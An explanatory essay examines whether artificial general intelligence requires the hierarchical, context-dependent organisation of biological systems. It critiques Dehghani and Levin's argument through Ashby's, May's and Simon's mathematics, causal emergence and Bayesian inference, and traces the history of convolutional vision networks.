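# Hierarchy and context in biological computation as design principles for artificial general intelligence

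## What it means to copy a brain

Brain-inspired AI takes a specific feature of its design from nervous systems. Bio-inspired AI is the wider class, which also borrows from cells, bodies, development and evolution. As early as 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) traces the first artificial neural network to that description.

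Some researchers now make the stronger claim that intelligence as general as a person's depends on how living systems arrange their processing, in nested levels whose function changes with context, and that machines will need the same arrangement. Whether this is true depends a good deal on the meanings of "levels", "context" and "the same", terms that people use loosely.

### Brains, levels and context

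A neuron is a cell that gathers signals from other cells and, when enough of them arrive close together, sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, junctions where the pulse makes the next neuron either more or less likely to fire. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and most neuroscientists think this is the main way brains learn. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, is divided into areas with different jobs. For instance, cells in some visual areas respond to edges, and cells in others respond to whole faces. Most links between areas run in both directions. The whole brain runs on about 20 watts (*Cognitive computational neuroscience*, 2018).

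A hierarchy is organised in levels, which can be levels of abstraction, timescale or control. A person making soup from a recipe involves all three. In the recipe, strokes of ink make up letters, letters make up words, and words make up the instruction to chop an onion. This is a hierarchy of abstraction because each level drops some detail from the one below, starting with the typeface. The cooking forms a hierarchy of timescale, since the knife moves a few times a second, the onion takes a minute and the soup takes an hour. It also forms a hierarchy of control, because the decision to make soup determines which step comes next, and the step determines what the hand does. If the guests cancel and the cook abandons the soup, the steps and hand movements stop too.

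Hierarchies of abstraction, speed and control can easily occur separately, although in the kitchen the slow, abstract level is also the one in charge. A network that labels photographs may have dozens of levels of abstraction, all running at the same speed, with none directing another. An air traffic controller directs pilots but issues instructions more often than any one pilot changes course. An experiment that finds a benefit from one kind of hierarchy therefore gives little evidence about the other two.

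Context dependence means that a system processes the same input differently according to its goal, its state or its surroundings. For example, the same vertical stroke beside a pair of curves reads as "B" between an A and a C, and as "13" between a 12 and a 14. The context has to reach the place where the input is processed. In brains, top-down feedback carries some of this context through signals from higher levels that change processing at lower levels. These signals can act by gating, which means multiplying a unit's activity to turn it up, down or off.

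### Deep networks, backpropagation and transformers

The units of an artificial neural network are much simpler than neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which represents the strength of a synapse. It then adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces any negative sum with zero. A deep network stacks many layers of these units, each feeding the next. The non-linear step allows a large enough network to approximate almost any relation between inputs and outputs, whereas without it any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, counts the units, the non-linearity and the layered architecture among the features that deep learning took from biology. Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, follow biology more closely because their layout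 is based on that of the visual cortex.

A new network has random weights and gives useless answers. Backpropagation, the standard training method, improves the weights in small steps. The network processes an example, and the training software measures how far the output is from the right answer. The software then works backwards from the output, one layer at a time, and computes how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with more examples, often for trillions of words of text. Etter calls the method "famously biologically implausible". One difficulty is that the backward pass needs an exact copy of the forward weights, but synapses generally carry signals in only one direction.

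The transformer is the neural network design behind today's leading AI models. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and blends their information into the current token's list, weighted by relevance. After "river", for example, the numbers for "bank" shift towards water and away from money. A small network then processes each list separately, and the next layer repeats both operations. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software selects one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict the next token on an enormous amount of text, then train it further on human judgements and on tasks with checkable answers.

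Today's AI already has some hierarchy and context dependence. A transformer's layers form a hierarchy of abstraction, and attention makes the model process each word according to the words around it. The other two hierarchies are harder to find in the standard design. Every layer runs once per token, so no layer is slower than another. Later layers also don't alter earlier ones within the same pass, although the text already written influences later passes.

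### Four depths of copying

"Copying the brain" can mean anything from taking inspiration from it to rebuilding its tissue. Three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr, which *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) sets out for engineers, help to sort the cases. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns how neurons, or lines of code, carry out those steps. The table lists four depths of copying alongside Marr's levels, using learning from reward as the example.

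| Depth of copying | What the engineer takes | Example: learning from reward | Marr's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principle | An idea, with the steps left open | Learn from the gap between expected and actual reward | Computational, or a loose limit on the algorithm |
| Algorithm | The steps and the quantities they use | Temporal-difference learning: correct each prediction using the reward that follows and the next prediction | Algorithmic |
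| Circuit | Types of cell and the wiring between them | Excitatory and inhibitory units, with a reward signal that switches learning on at certain connections | Implementation |
| Physical substrate | The physical behaviour of the tissue | A chip whose units exchange spikes and keep memory beside computation | Implementation |

Each depth of copying in this example leaves out much of what happens in the brain. Neuroscientists have proposed that the chemical dopamine carries the temporal-difference error, the mismatch between successive predictions. Computer scientists had the algorithm first, so "copying" applies only loosely to that row. Etter describes a cortical circuit that could use such a signal. One class of inhibitory cell, named SOM after a molecule it produces, normally damps the input branches of excitatory neurons. Signals of reward or attention activate another class, VIP cells,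 which silence the SOM cells. While the damping is off, synapses on those branches can change. The same input may thus cause a lasting change or none, depending on what the animal is doing.

An engineer who copies the algorithm ignores all of this. Whether that loses anything has to be tested, because adding circuit detail doesn't automatically improve a network. Etter reports that networks which keep excitatory and inhibitory units separate, as brains do, can train as efficiently as ordinary networks if the inhibition keeps the excitatory signals centred and on a standard scale. They did not train more efficiently than the ordinary networks.

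Marr's scheme fits the four depths imperfectly. It puts circuit and substrate on one level, although an engineer can copy a wiring diagram in ordinary software without copying the physics. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a work on assessing consciousness in AI, raises a similar objection and splits implementation into a system's causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling to its environment. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that neural networks also blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Brains may blur it further. Marr took inspiration from computers, which engineers build to match a high-level description, but brains evolved without that constraint. If the brain's algorithm can't be cleanly separated from its circuit, an engineer who wants the brain's abilities may have to copy more of the circuit than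 the table suggests.

Deciding how deeply to copy a brain is mainly a tradeoff between the effort required and the risk of leaving out something important. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes this tradeoff for researchers who want safer AI. A biophysically detailed simulation of a whole brain is probably many years away and would waste a great deal of computation. But it is hard to forecast which properties of the brain are critical, so copying only the upper levels could miss one of them. The same reasoning applies to anyone who wants more capable AI.

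### General intelligence, and AI in December 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI system that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers dispute the definition. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of adaptability, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human does. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outdo people at most economically valuable work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to any definition based on human abilities, because those abilities are themselves specialised. That is a fair point about the word "general", but a human standard suits a debate over whether to copy human brains.

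These differences became apparent in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither gave a definition or a test. A few months earlier, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) had warned that the same system can count as AGI or not depending on which measure is used, and Astra comes close to being such a case. On ARC Prize's test of unfamiliar games, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, it scored 41.4%, according to 吴 (2026) in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The games result is consistent with Astra being AGI under ARC Prize's definition, but the workflow score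 counts against it under OpenAI's.

By December 2026 leading AI models could do things that few specialists can, but they still made mistakes on simple visual questions. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of code, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two bodies responsible for proof-checking software endorsed it the day after its release. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts designed AI experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 simple visual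 questions, written in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but got all sixteen tries at a group right only 86% of the time on average. Across 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where a line leads.

People are not obviously more reliable. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, and their human raters, who answered each question once, got 91% right on the final set. The errors are more telling than the score, because today's models fail on different tasks than people do, whatever their designs have in common with the visual cortex. People did best on vision and worst on mathematics and logic, while the models showed the reverse order. Longer reasoning barely helped the models on visual tasks. Cutting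 the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon lowered its score by 42 percentage points on mathematical tasks and 3 on visual ones.

ARC Prize found that, at the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its internal reasoning state between requests and condensed long histories. How a system organises its memory can evidently matter a great deal. This gives some support to the view that organisation is important, but not yet to the view that it should be biological.

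### Necessary, useful or the best route

Arguments about biology and AI often slide between three questions, which call for different evidence.

A biological feature is necessary for general intelligence if no system could be generally intelligent without it. A single generally intelligent system that lacked the feature would show that it isn't necessary. Studying brains alone can't show that a feature is necessary, because all known brains come from a single evolutionary history and may share features for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Failed attempts at copying don't settle the question either. Etter acknowledges a long record of them and suggests that they often reflect gaps in our understanding of biology. That may well be true, but it also means that someone who believes a feature is necessary can dismiss almost any failure as a bad copy.

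Experiments can test whether a brain-like feature is useful. Researchers can run an ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. They can also compare designs at matched compute, so that the brain-like one doesn't do better merely because it uses more computation. Achterberg and colleagues (2023) argue for roughly this kind of usefulness in *Building artificial neural circuits for domain-general cognition*. They suggest that features of brains may point engineers in valuable directions within a vast space of possible designs, which can be true even if other designs would work as well.

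Deciding whether copying a brain feature is the best route means comparing it with other uses of the same money, chips and years, such as building larger transformers or automating the search for better designs. Even a necessary feature may not be worth copying if ordinary training produces it anyway, or if engineers would find it sooner by trial and error.

The answers can also change with how much of the brain's detail is copied. General intelligence may well require memory that outlasts the current input, but that would not mean a machine needs a hippocampus, the structure that helps form such memories in mammals, or anything wired like one.

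## The argument that general intelligence needs hierarchy and context

Two papers argue that AGI calls for the kind of organisation found in living things, though the later one makes a weaker claim. In *Design of the Artificial* (2017, revised 2023), the MIT researcher Nima Dehghani argued that context-dependent processing in a hierarchical architecture, reached by evolutionary tinkering, is "key to building AGI", which comes close to calling these features necessary. Dehghani and the biologist Michael Levin extended the argument from brains to cells and tissues in *Bio-inspired AI* (2024), but they mostly presented the features as useful, writing that biology should "inspire, not constrain" the design of AI.

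Neither paper sets out its argument step by step, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. Living intelligence depends on context. Higher levels of organisation change what lower levels do, so the same input has different effects at different times.
2. In a changing world such a system has no fixed best answer to look up, so it has to find workable answers by trial and error.
3. To cope with a varied environment, the system needs at least as much variety in its own states. That takes more components and more connections.
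4. Beyond some density of connections, a large system becomes unstable.
5. Organisation into modules and levels keeps the system stable, and makes it easier to build, repair and improve.
6. General intelligence therefore needs a hierarchical, context-dependent organisation. Methods without it, among which both papers count Bayesian inference, can't get there.

Step 1 describes organisms, and few biologists would dispute its basic observation. Steps 2 to 5 rely on results from ecology and from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and control. The mathematics is mostly sound, but it tends to favour systems whose parts are fairly independent of one another, which is hard to reconcile with step 1.

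### Trial and error with 1,000 switches

Suppose a machine works only when 1,000 on/off switches are all in the right position, and each test takes a second. If the only feedback is a single lamp that lights when every switch is right, there are 2^1000 combinations to search, or about 10^301, and testing them all would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. If each switch has its own lamp instead, setting them one at a time takes about 500 seconds, because about half are already right and the others need one change each, and setting them all at once takes one second.

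Dehghani uses these figures to show the advantage of trial and error. They go back to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose book *Design for a Brain* uses 1,000 variables instead of switches, each with an even chance of settling each second. Ashby's arithmetic contains two errors, both negligible compared with 10^301. His formula gives 2,000 seconds for variables that settle one after another, but he printed about eight minutes. He gave half a second for variables that settle in parallel, but the slowest of the thousand would take about 11 seconds on average.

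All three procedures use trial and error, however, and the saving comes from the extra 999 lamps. A lamp for a single switch is useful only if that switch's right position doesn't depend on the positions of the others. The advantage shrinks very quickly as more switches depend on one another. If the switches work in groups of ten, and a group's lamp lights only when all ten are right, each group has 1,024 combinations, and searching every group in parallel takes up to 17 minutes. With groups of 50, it takes up to 36 million years.

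Ashby pointed out that a learner driver swerves when trying to change gear, whereas a skilled driver can change gear and steer independently. He also wrote that a system made of fully independent parts adapts quickly but "cannot represent a complex biological system". As a compromise, he proposed subsystems that interact only some of the time, so that the whole can adapt piece by piece. This supports a partly modular design. It also suggests a drawback of the top-down influence in step 1, because the more one level changes what another does, the harder it is to tune either separately.

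Ordinary deep learning already gives every weight its own feedback through backpropagation, which engineers derived from calculus without copying how an organism is organised. This feedback is reliable only close to the current weights, which is one reason training takes small steps.

### Requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety describes a limit on how well a regulator can hold an outcome steady against disturbances. Assume that, for any one response, different disturbances produce different outcomes. With D possible disturbances and R possible responses, the regulator can't reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. For example, if there are 12 disturbances, a regulator with three responses leaves at least four outcomes, and it needs 12 responses to leave only one.

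This condition is necessary for good control but not sufficient, because a regulator with enough responses may still choose the wrong ones. The law also doesn't require a hierarchy, since a flat table with one response for each disturbance satisfies it.

Dehghani and Levin state Ashby's law in a more demanding form, in which the control mechanism needs at least as much variety as the system and its environment together. No brain could meet this requirement if it were taken literally, since a brain's environment contains other brains. Ashby's condition counts only the disturbances that affect the outcome, and regularities in the world reduce the variety a regulator needs. For example, a thermostat that meets a draught, sunshine or neither in each minute faces 3^60 possible sequences in an hour, about 4 × 10^28, but it needs only three responses because it can deal with the minutes one at a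 time.

A better argument from variety to hierarchy needs an extra premise about the environment. A lookup table for the whole of human life would be far too big to store or learn, so any practical regulator has to exploit patterns in its environment. If those patterns are hierarchical, a hierarchical regulator is a sensible design. Dehghani offers some evidence from anatomy. Nervous systems show more internal variety and more levels as we move from the worm *C. elegans* through the fruit fly, mouse and macaque to humans. But these animals also differ enormously in their number of neurons, their bodies and how long they have to learn, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the levels.

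### When large networks become unstable

In 1970 Mark Gardner and Ashby ran computer simulations of randomly connected systems and found that stability dropped suddenly once the connections became dense enough. Two years later the ecologist Robert May derived a general condition, which Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, restates and criticises. Take n variables, each of which would return to equilibrium by itself at a rate of 1. Then connect a random fraction C of the possible pairs, with strengths that average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. When n is large, the system almost certainly recovers from small disturbances if

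σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly doesn't if the left side is greater than 1. The left side measures how fast the interactions can make a disturbance grow, and the 1 is how fast each variable damps it.

With C = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, a system of 100 variables gives 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95, which is just stable. A system of 200 gives 0.3 × √20 ≈ 1.34, which is unstable. The limit is about 111 variables.

Size alone doesn't make a system unstable, which weakens this argument for breaking large systems into modules. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) points out that stability depends on the average number of links per variable, nC, and not on the number of variables, although networks are less stable when some variables have many more links than others. With these strengths, a system of a million variables would pass the test if each had 11 links.

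Splitting this system into modules does not alone make it stable. If the 200 variables are divided into two separate halves and the total number of links stays the same, each half has 100 variables and a connection density of 0.2, so the result is again 0.3 × √20 ≈ 1.34. Keeping the density at 0.1 would make each half stable, but only because half of the links are gone.

May suggested that arranging interactions in blocks would help. In his example, random systems of 12 species were essentially never stable, but 35% were stable when he put the species in three blocks of four with the same number of links. His formula treats the two arrangements as equal (12 × 0.15 = 4 × 0.45), but it describes large systems, and blocks of only four species are fairly often stable by chance when it predicts instability. Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016), in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*,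 tested the idea on systems of 1,000 species in two groups. With groups of equal size, modularity had no effect on stability when the average interaction was zero or positive, and moderately improved it when the average was negative. With unequal groups, modularity often reduced stability. In simulated food webs, where larger species eat smaller ones, the benefit almost disappeared.

The signs of the connections can matter more than the modules. In a predator–prey pair, one species gains from the interaction and the other loses, so the correlation between the two effects, ρ, is negative. Thorne writes that Stefano Allesina and Si Tang showed in 2012 that the stability condition then becomes σ√(nC)(1 + ρ) < 1. With ρ = −0.5, the left side for the unstable system of 200 variables drops from 1.34 to 0.67, making the system comfortably stable. Their paper, *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*,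 reports that predator–prey networks can be arbitrarily large and remain stable if the pairs are tightly coupled, but that adding a realistic food-web structure makes stability less likely. Real ecosystems depart further from May's assumptions. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (2016) concludes that random matrices can't predict their stability, because real interaction strengths are neither independent nor drawn from one distribution.

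In *RNNs of RNNs*, Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021) give the closest result for neural networks. They study combinations of recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself. Connecting stable networks doesn't generally produce a stable whole, even in very simple linear systems. They identify two kinds of connection that preserve a strong form of stability, in which the effect of the network's starting state quickly fades. One is a hierarchy in which upstream networks affect downstream ones but not the reverse. The other is balanced negative feedback. In the simplest case, if the matrix L_ij holds the connections from network j to network i, balance means that L_ij must equal −L_ji^T, so the connections in the two directions are equal in strength and opposite in sign.

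So hierarchy protects stability automatically only when it has no top-down feedback. The feedback that step 1 requires must meet a further condition to keep the network stable. Kozachkov and colleagues built networks that met this condition and trained them to classify images shown one pixel at a time. The networks set a record on this task for recurrent networks with guaranteed stability. In one version, they left the subnetworks fixed and trained only the connections between them.

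May's condition is less relevant to the transformer because a single pass through its layers contains no loops and ends after a fixed number of steps. Signals can still grow too large from layer to layer, but engineers control this by rescaling them.

### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, told a parable about two watchmakers in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. Their watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces if he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When Hora is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is assembling.

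Let p be the chance of an interruption at each step, and E_k the average number of steps needed to complete k in a row. The watchmaker first has to complete k − 1 steps and then attempt one more, which with probability p sends everything back to the start. This gives E_k = E_(k−1) + 1 + pE_k, and therefore

E_k = ((1 − p)^(−k) − 1) / p

Tempus must complete 1,000 steps in a row to finish a watch. Hora builds 100 small subassemblies, then ten larger ones, then the watch itself, and each of these 111 assemblies takes ten steps in a row.

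| Chance of interruption per step | Tempus, average steps | Hora, average steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,974 |

Simon's estimate for the 1% case was about 4,000, twice the exact figure. He compared the work each man loses in an average interrupted attempt, which he put at 100 parts for Tempus and five for Hora. But most of Hora's attempts succeed and take the full ten steps, so this method underestimates Hora's time by about half.

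The size of Hora's advantage depends almost entirely on how likely interruptions are. With a 0.1% chance of interruption Hora is only 1.5 times as fast, and with no interruptions Hora is slower because of the extra joining. An engineer who trains a neural network can save a copy of the weights every hour, so a power cut loses at most an hour's work, however interconnected the network is. The parable works better as an explanation of why evolution would produce modular organisms than as an argument that an artificial mind must be modular. Dehghani also draws a more practical lesson from it, that separate modules can be repaired and improved without stopping the whole system, which is a real benefit but only for maintenance.

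The watch's levels are parts within parts, so the parable can't show that a mind needs levels of abstraction, timescale or control. Hora's method also requires subassemblies that hold together without the rest of the watch. Simon called such systems "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger than those between parts. Dehghani cites Simon's essay but describes the hierarchy of advanced nervous systems as "non-decomposable". If that is right, the parable is a poor model for brains. Kozachkov and colleagues also think one can't reasonably assume near-decomposability, because there is so much feedback between brain areas.

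### Top-down causation and causal emergence

Top-down causation, in which the state of a whole changes what its parts do, has an ordinary sense and a controversial one. In the ordinary sense, thirst changes how an animal's visual neurons respond to the sight of water, through signals between neurons that ordinary physics can fully explain. In the controversial sense, the whole has causal powers that no account of its parts could explain. Dehghani and Levin think feedback from large to small scales in biology "hints at" this stronger kind. Dehghani's view of what the feedback does seems to have shifted. In the first version of the 2017 paper, Dehghani wrote that goal-directed processing at the large scale can "recapitulate" the small-scale dynamics, and in the revision that it can "reconfigure" them.

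Both papers cite work by Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, who in 2013 proposed a way to measure causal emergence. Their measure, effective information, is the number of bits a system's state reveals about its state one step earlier, if the system is set to each possible starting state equally often. It is high when each state reliably leads to a different next state, and low when outcomes are random or many states lead to the same one. Causal emergence occurs when a coarser description, which groups some states together, has more effective information than the detailed one.

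A simple example is a machine with eight states. From any of the first seven it jumps at random to one of those seven, and from the eighth it always stays put. If the experiment starts the machine in each state equally often, the next states are also equally common, which gives 3 bits of uncertainty. The random jumps account for ⅞ × log₂7 ≈ 2.46 bits of this, so the effective information is about 0.54 bits. If the first seven states are grouped as A and the eighth is called B, A always leads to A and B always leads to B, so the coarse description has 1 bit of effective information. By this measure, causes determine effects more strongly at the coarse level than at the fine one.

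Critics reply that the two figures come from different experiments. The detailed version puts the machine in the eighth state one time in eight, while the coarse version does so half the time. If the detailed experiment also used the eighth state half the time, it would give exactly one bit too. In general, grouping states can never increase the information from a fixed experiment. Defenders answer that the choice of experiment is sensible, since a person who could control only A and B would run that one. They compare coarse states to an error-correcting code, which sends more information through a noisy line by using only the signals that noise won't scramble.

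The defenders are right that the measure is useful, because it can identify the level at which a system is easiest to control or explain. But it doesn't establish the stronger kind of top-down causation. The calculation for A and B used only the probabilities of the eight detailed states, so the fine level already contained everything at the coarse level. The phenomenon also occurs in nonliving systems. When a chess program moves from its opening routine to its endgame routine, millions of transistors start behaving differently.

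For an engineer, the more pressing question is how a high-level goal produces changes in low-level components. Dehghani acknowledges that a successful model would have to convert large-scale goals into computational rules for networks and single neurons. The 2024 paper leaves the same task to future models. Training by reward already does a version of this by turning a goal into changes to individual weights, although biology may well have better methods.

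### Can Bayesian inference produce general intelligence?

Bayesian inference starts with a prior for each hypothesis, which is its probability before the evidence comes in. It multiplies each prior by how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Dehghani writes that this method is "simply unable" to achieve the generality of intelligence. One of Dehghani's reasons, taken from the philosopher Karl Popper, is that even science doesn't advance by induction. Dehghani and Levin blame predefined priors, which they say limit exploration and adaptability.

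The complaint about priors is partly right, but it applies only to narrow priors and exact calculation. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, and a reasoner whose hypotheses leave out the truth will settle on the least bad of them. Exact Bayesian calculation is also far too slow for most rich problems. But some Bayesian models add new categories as data arrive, and others learn their priors from earlier tasks. In principle, a model can even give some probability to every computable hypothesis, although no computer could carry out the full calculation.

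Bayesian methods can also explore by trial and error. In Thompson sampling, a program picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, acts as if it were true, and updates on the result, so it still occasionally tries unlikely options. When a population evolves, reproduction multiplies each variant's share by its fitness and rescales the shares, which is the same calculation as Bayes' rule with fitness in place of predictive success. Mutation then adds new variants, whereas a Bayesian reasoner with a fixed list of hypotheses can't add new ones. The narrower claim that general intelligence needs some way to generate new hypotheses is quite plausible, but it is no reason to exclude Bayesian inference from a larger system that can generate them.

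The objection to hierarchical Bayesian models is odd, because these models have both hierarchy and context, the features recommended in the two papers. People read the same ambiguous mark as "B" among letters and as "13" among numbers. A Bayesian model can easily do the same if it has a higher level for "this is a word" or "this is a list of numbers", which provides context for interpreting the mark at the level below. If the mark fits both readings equally well and the higher level makes "B" 99% likely, the model reads it as "B" with 99% probability.

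### The case studies, and what could refute the argument

Dehghani and Levin say their case studies validate their principles, but each gives a different and limited kind of support. Convolutional networks show that a hierarchy of abstraction, an idea from biology, worked very well for recognising images. Xenobots, small living machines made of frog cells, show that an evolutionary algorithm can design working bodies. The comparison between transformers and astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell, came after engineers had already built transformers, and the paper describes what astrocyte-like additions "could" achieve. The last case is a set of proposals for improving large language models through hierarchy, interaction with environments and causal reasoning. None of the cases compares systems with and without the proposed organisation at matched compute. Dehghani and Levin also chose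 the cases as successes, so they can't show how often copying biology fails.

The principles are also too loose to settle many design decisions. "Use hierarchy and context" doesn't determine how many levels to build, whether they should differ in abstraction, speed or authority, or what should pass between them. It is unclear what would count as a failure. Under the papers' wording, if a company built an AGI from a standard transformer, a critic could say the argument was wrong because nobody copied the multi-scale organisation of life, and a supporter could say it was right because a transformer has layers and attention. The supporter could cite Dehghani's 2017 suggestion that depth may explain some of deep learning's success.

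Narrower versions of the argument would be easier to refute. One could claim that top-down gating improves performance on tasks where the goal keeps changing, or that a slow module directing a fast one outperforms a single-speed network of the same size. An ablation at matched compute could refute either claim. The feedback condition from Kozachkov and colleagues is similarly specific, since an engineer can implement it in a network and a mathematician can check the proof.

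## Hierarchy in vision, from visual cortex to deep networks

The clearest success in copying a biological hierarchy comes from vision, where a convolutional network started the deep learning boom in 2012. The hierarchy in such networks is only one of abstraction, from edges to objects.

### From simple cells to AlexNet

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while showing the cats bars and edges. Some neurons, which they named simple cells, fired only for a bar at a particular angle in a particular place. Complex cells also responded best to one angle, but kept firing when the bar moved a little. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that respond best to the same angle in neighbouring places, and fires when any of them does.

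The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima stacked several copies of this arrangement in the neocognitron, published in 1980. Its "S-cells" responded to a pattern, its "C-cells" kept responding when the pattern shifted slightly, and each pair of layers fed the next pair. The network learned to recognise handwritten characters without backpropagation, by strengthening the connections of whichever cells responded most. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a network with a similar layout to read handwritten zip codes. Banks later used LeCun's networks to read cheques.

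AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs from 1,000 categories. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet had eight layers and about 60 million weights, but its basic design was close to LeCun's. The main changes were 1.2 million training photographs and the use of graphics chips, which run convolutions fast. The layout came from biology, but the result also depended on this data and hardware.

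### Convolution and pooling

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. A 3×3 filter might have −1 in each cell of its left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right column. At each position, the network multiplies each of the nine pixels by the weight over it and adds the results. If the patch is dark (0) in its left and middle columns and bright (1) in its right column, the total is 3. If the whole patch is bright, the left and right columns cancel and the total is 0. The network then replaces any negative total with zero, so the outputs form a map of the places where a vertical edge has its bright side on the right.

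The filter uses the same nine weights at every position. By comparison, connecting each pixel of a 100×100 image to each of 10,000 outputs would take 100 million weights. Real layers have dozens or hundreds of filters, and each filter in the next layer takes all of their output maps as input, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners.

Pooling serves the same function as the complex cells. In its most common form, it divides each map into 2×2 blocks and keeps only the largest number in each. If an edge moves by one pixel but stays within its block, the result doesn't change.

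Stacking layers also widens the patch of the image that can affect a single unit. A unit in the first 3×3 layer covers 3×3 pixels. A unit in the second layer takes input from a 3×3 block of first-layer units, whose overlapping patches together cover 5×5 pixels. Pooling doubles the distance in pixels between neighbouring units, so the patch grows faster in later layers.

| Step | Patch without pooling | Patch with 2×2 pooling |
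|---|---|---|
| First 3×3 layer | 3×3 | 3×3 |
| Pooling | – | 4×4 |
| Second 3×3 layer | 5×5 | 8×8 |
| Pooling | – | 10×10 |
| Third 3×3 layer | 7×7 | 18×18 |

Three stacked 3×3 layers without pooling cover the same area as a single 7×7 filter, but with 27 weights instead of 49 and three non-linear steps instead of one. The area covered also grows from stage to stage along the ventral stream, the brain's main route for recognising objects. It runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Cells in V1 respond to a tiny part of the scene, while many IT cells respond to an object almost wherever it appears.

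### Why depth helps

A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units, so the case for depth has to be about cost. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, worked out how the cost grows. Let n be the number of inputs, ε the largest error allowed, and m the number of continuous derivatives the target function has, so that a larger m means a smoother function. To cover every such function, a shallow network needs on the order of

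ε^(−n/m)

units, and this is the best possible rate. Now suppose that the target has a special structure. With eight inputs, for instance, it might combine them in four pairs, combine the four results in two pairs, and then combine the last two. A deep network with the same tree structure needs only on the order of

(n − 1)ε^(−2/m)

units. With n = 8, m = 2 and ε = 0.1, the shallow network needs 0.1^(−4) = 10,000 units and the deep one needs 7 × 0.1^(−1) = 70. With 16 inputs, the figures are 100 million and 150. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they are a guide to growth and not to the exact size of a network.

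The proof for the deep network uses the fact that each of the tree's n − 1 junctions is a function of just two inputs. A small shallow network can approximate each function with on the order of ε^(−2/m) units. Errors from lower junctions travel upwards, but because the functions are smooth, each can magnify an error only by a limited factor. The theorem assumes units with smooth responses, though the paper gives a similar result for the common unit that replaces negative sums with zero.

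This reduction in units depends on the target function being compositional, with a structure that fits within the network's wiring. Under the theorem, depth has no guaranteed advantage for an arbitrary smooth function of eight inputs. The figure of 10,000 is the number of units a shallow network needs to cover all smooth functions, and it may need fewer for some compositional ones. However, Poggio and colleagues cite separate proofs that a shallow network needs exponentially many units for certain families of functions.

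They also tested networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Five-layer networks with local filters clearly outperformed fully connected networks of two and five layers, even when each position had its own filter weights. So the benefit came mainly from combining nearby inputs first, not from depth alone or shared weights. This makes the comparison with biology more plausible, since neurons in different parts of the cortex have no obvious way to share synaptic strengths.

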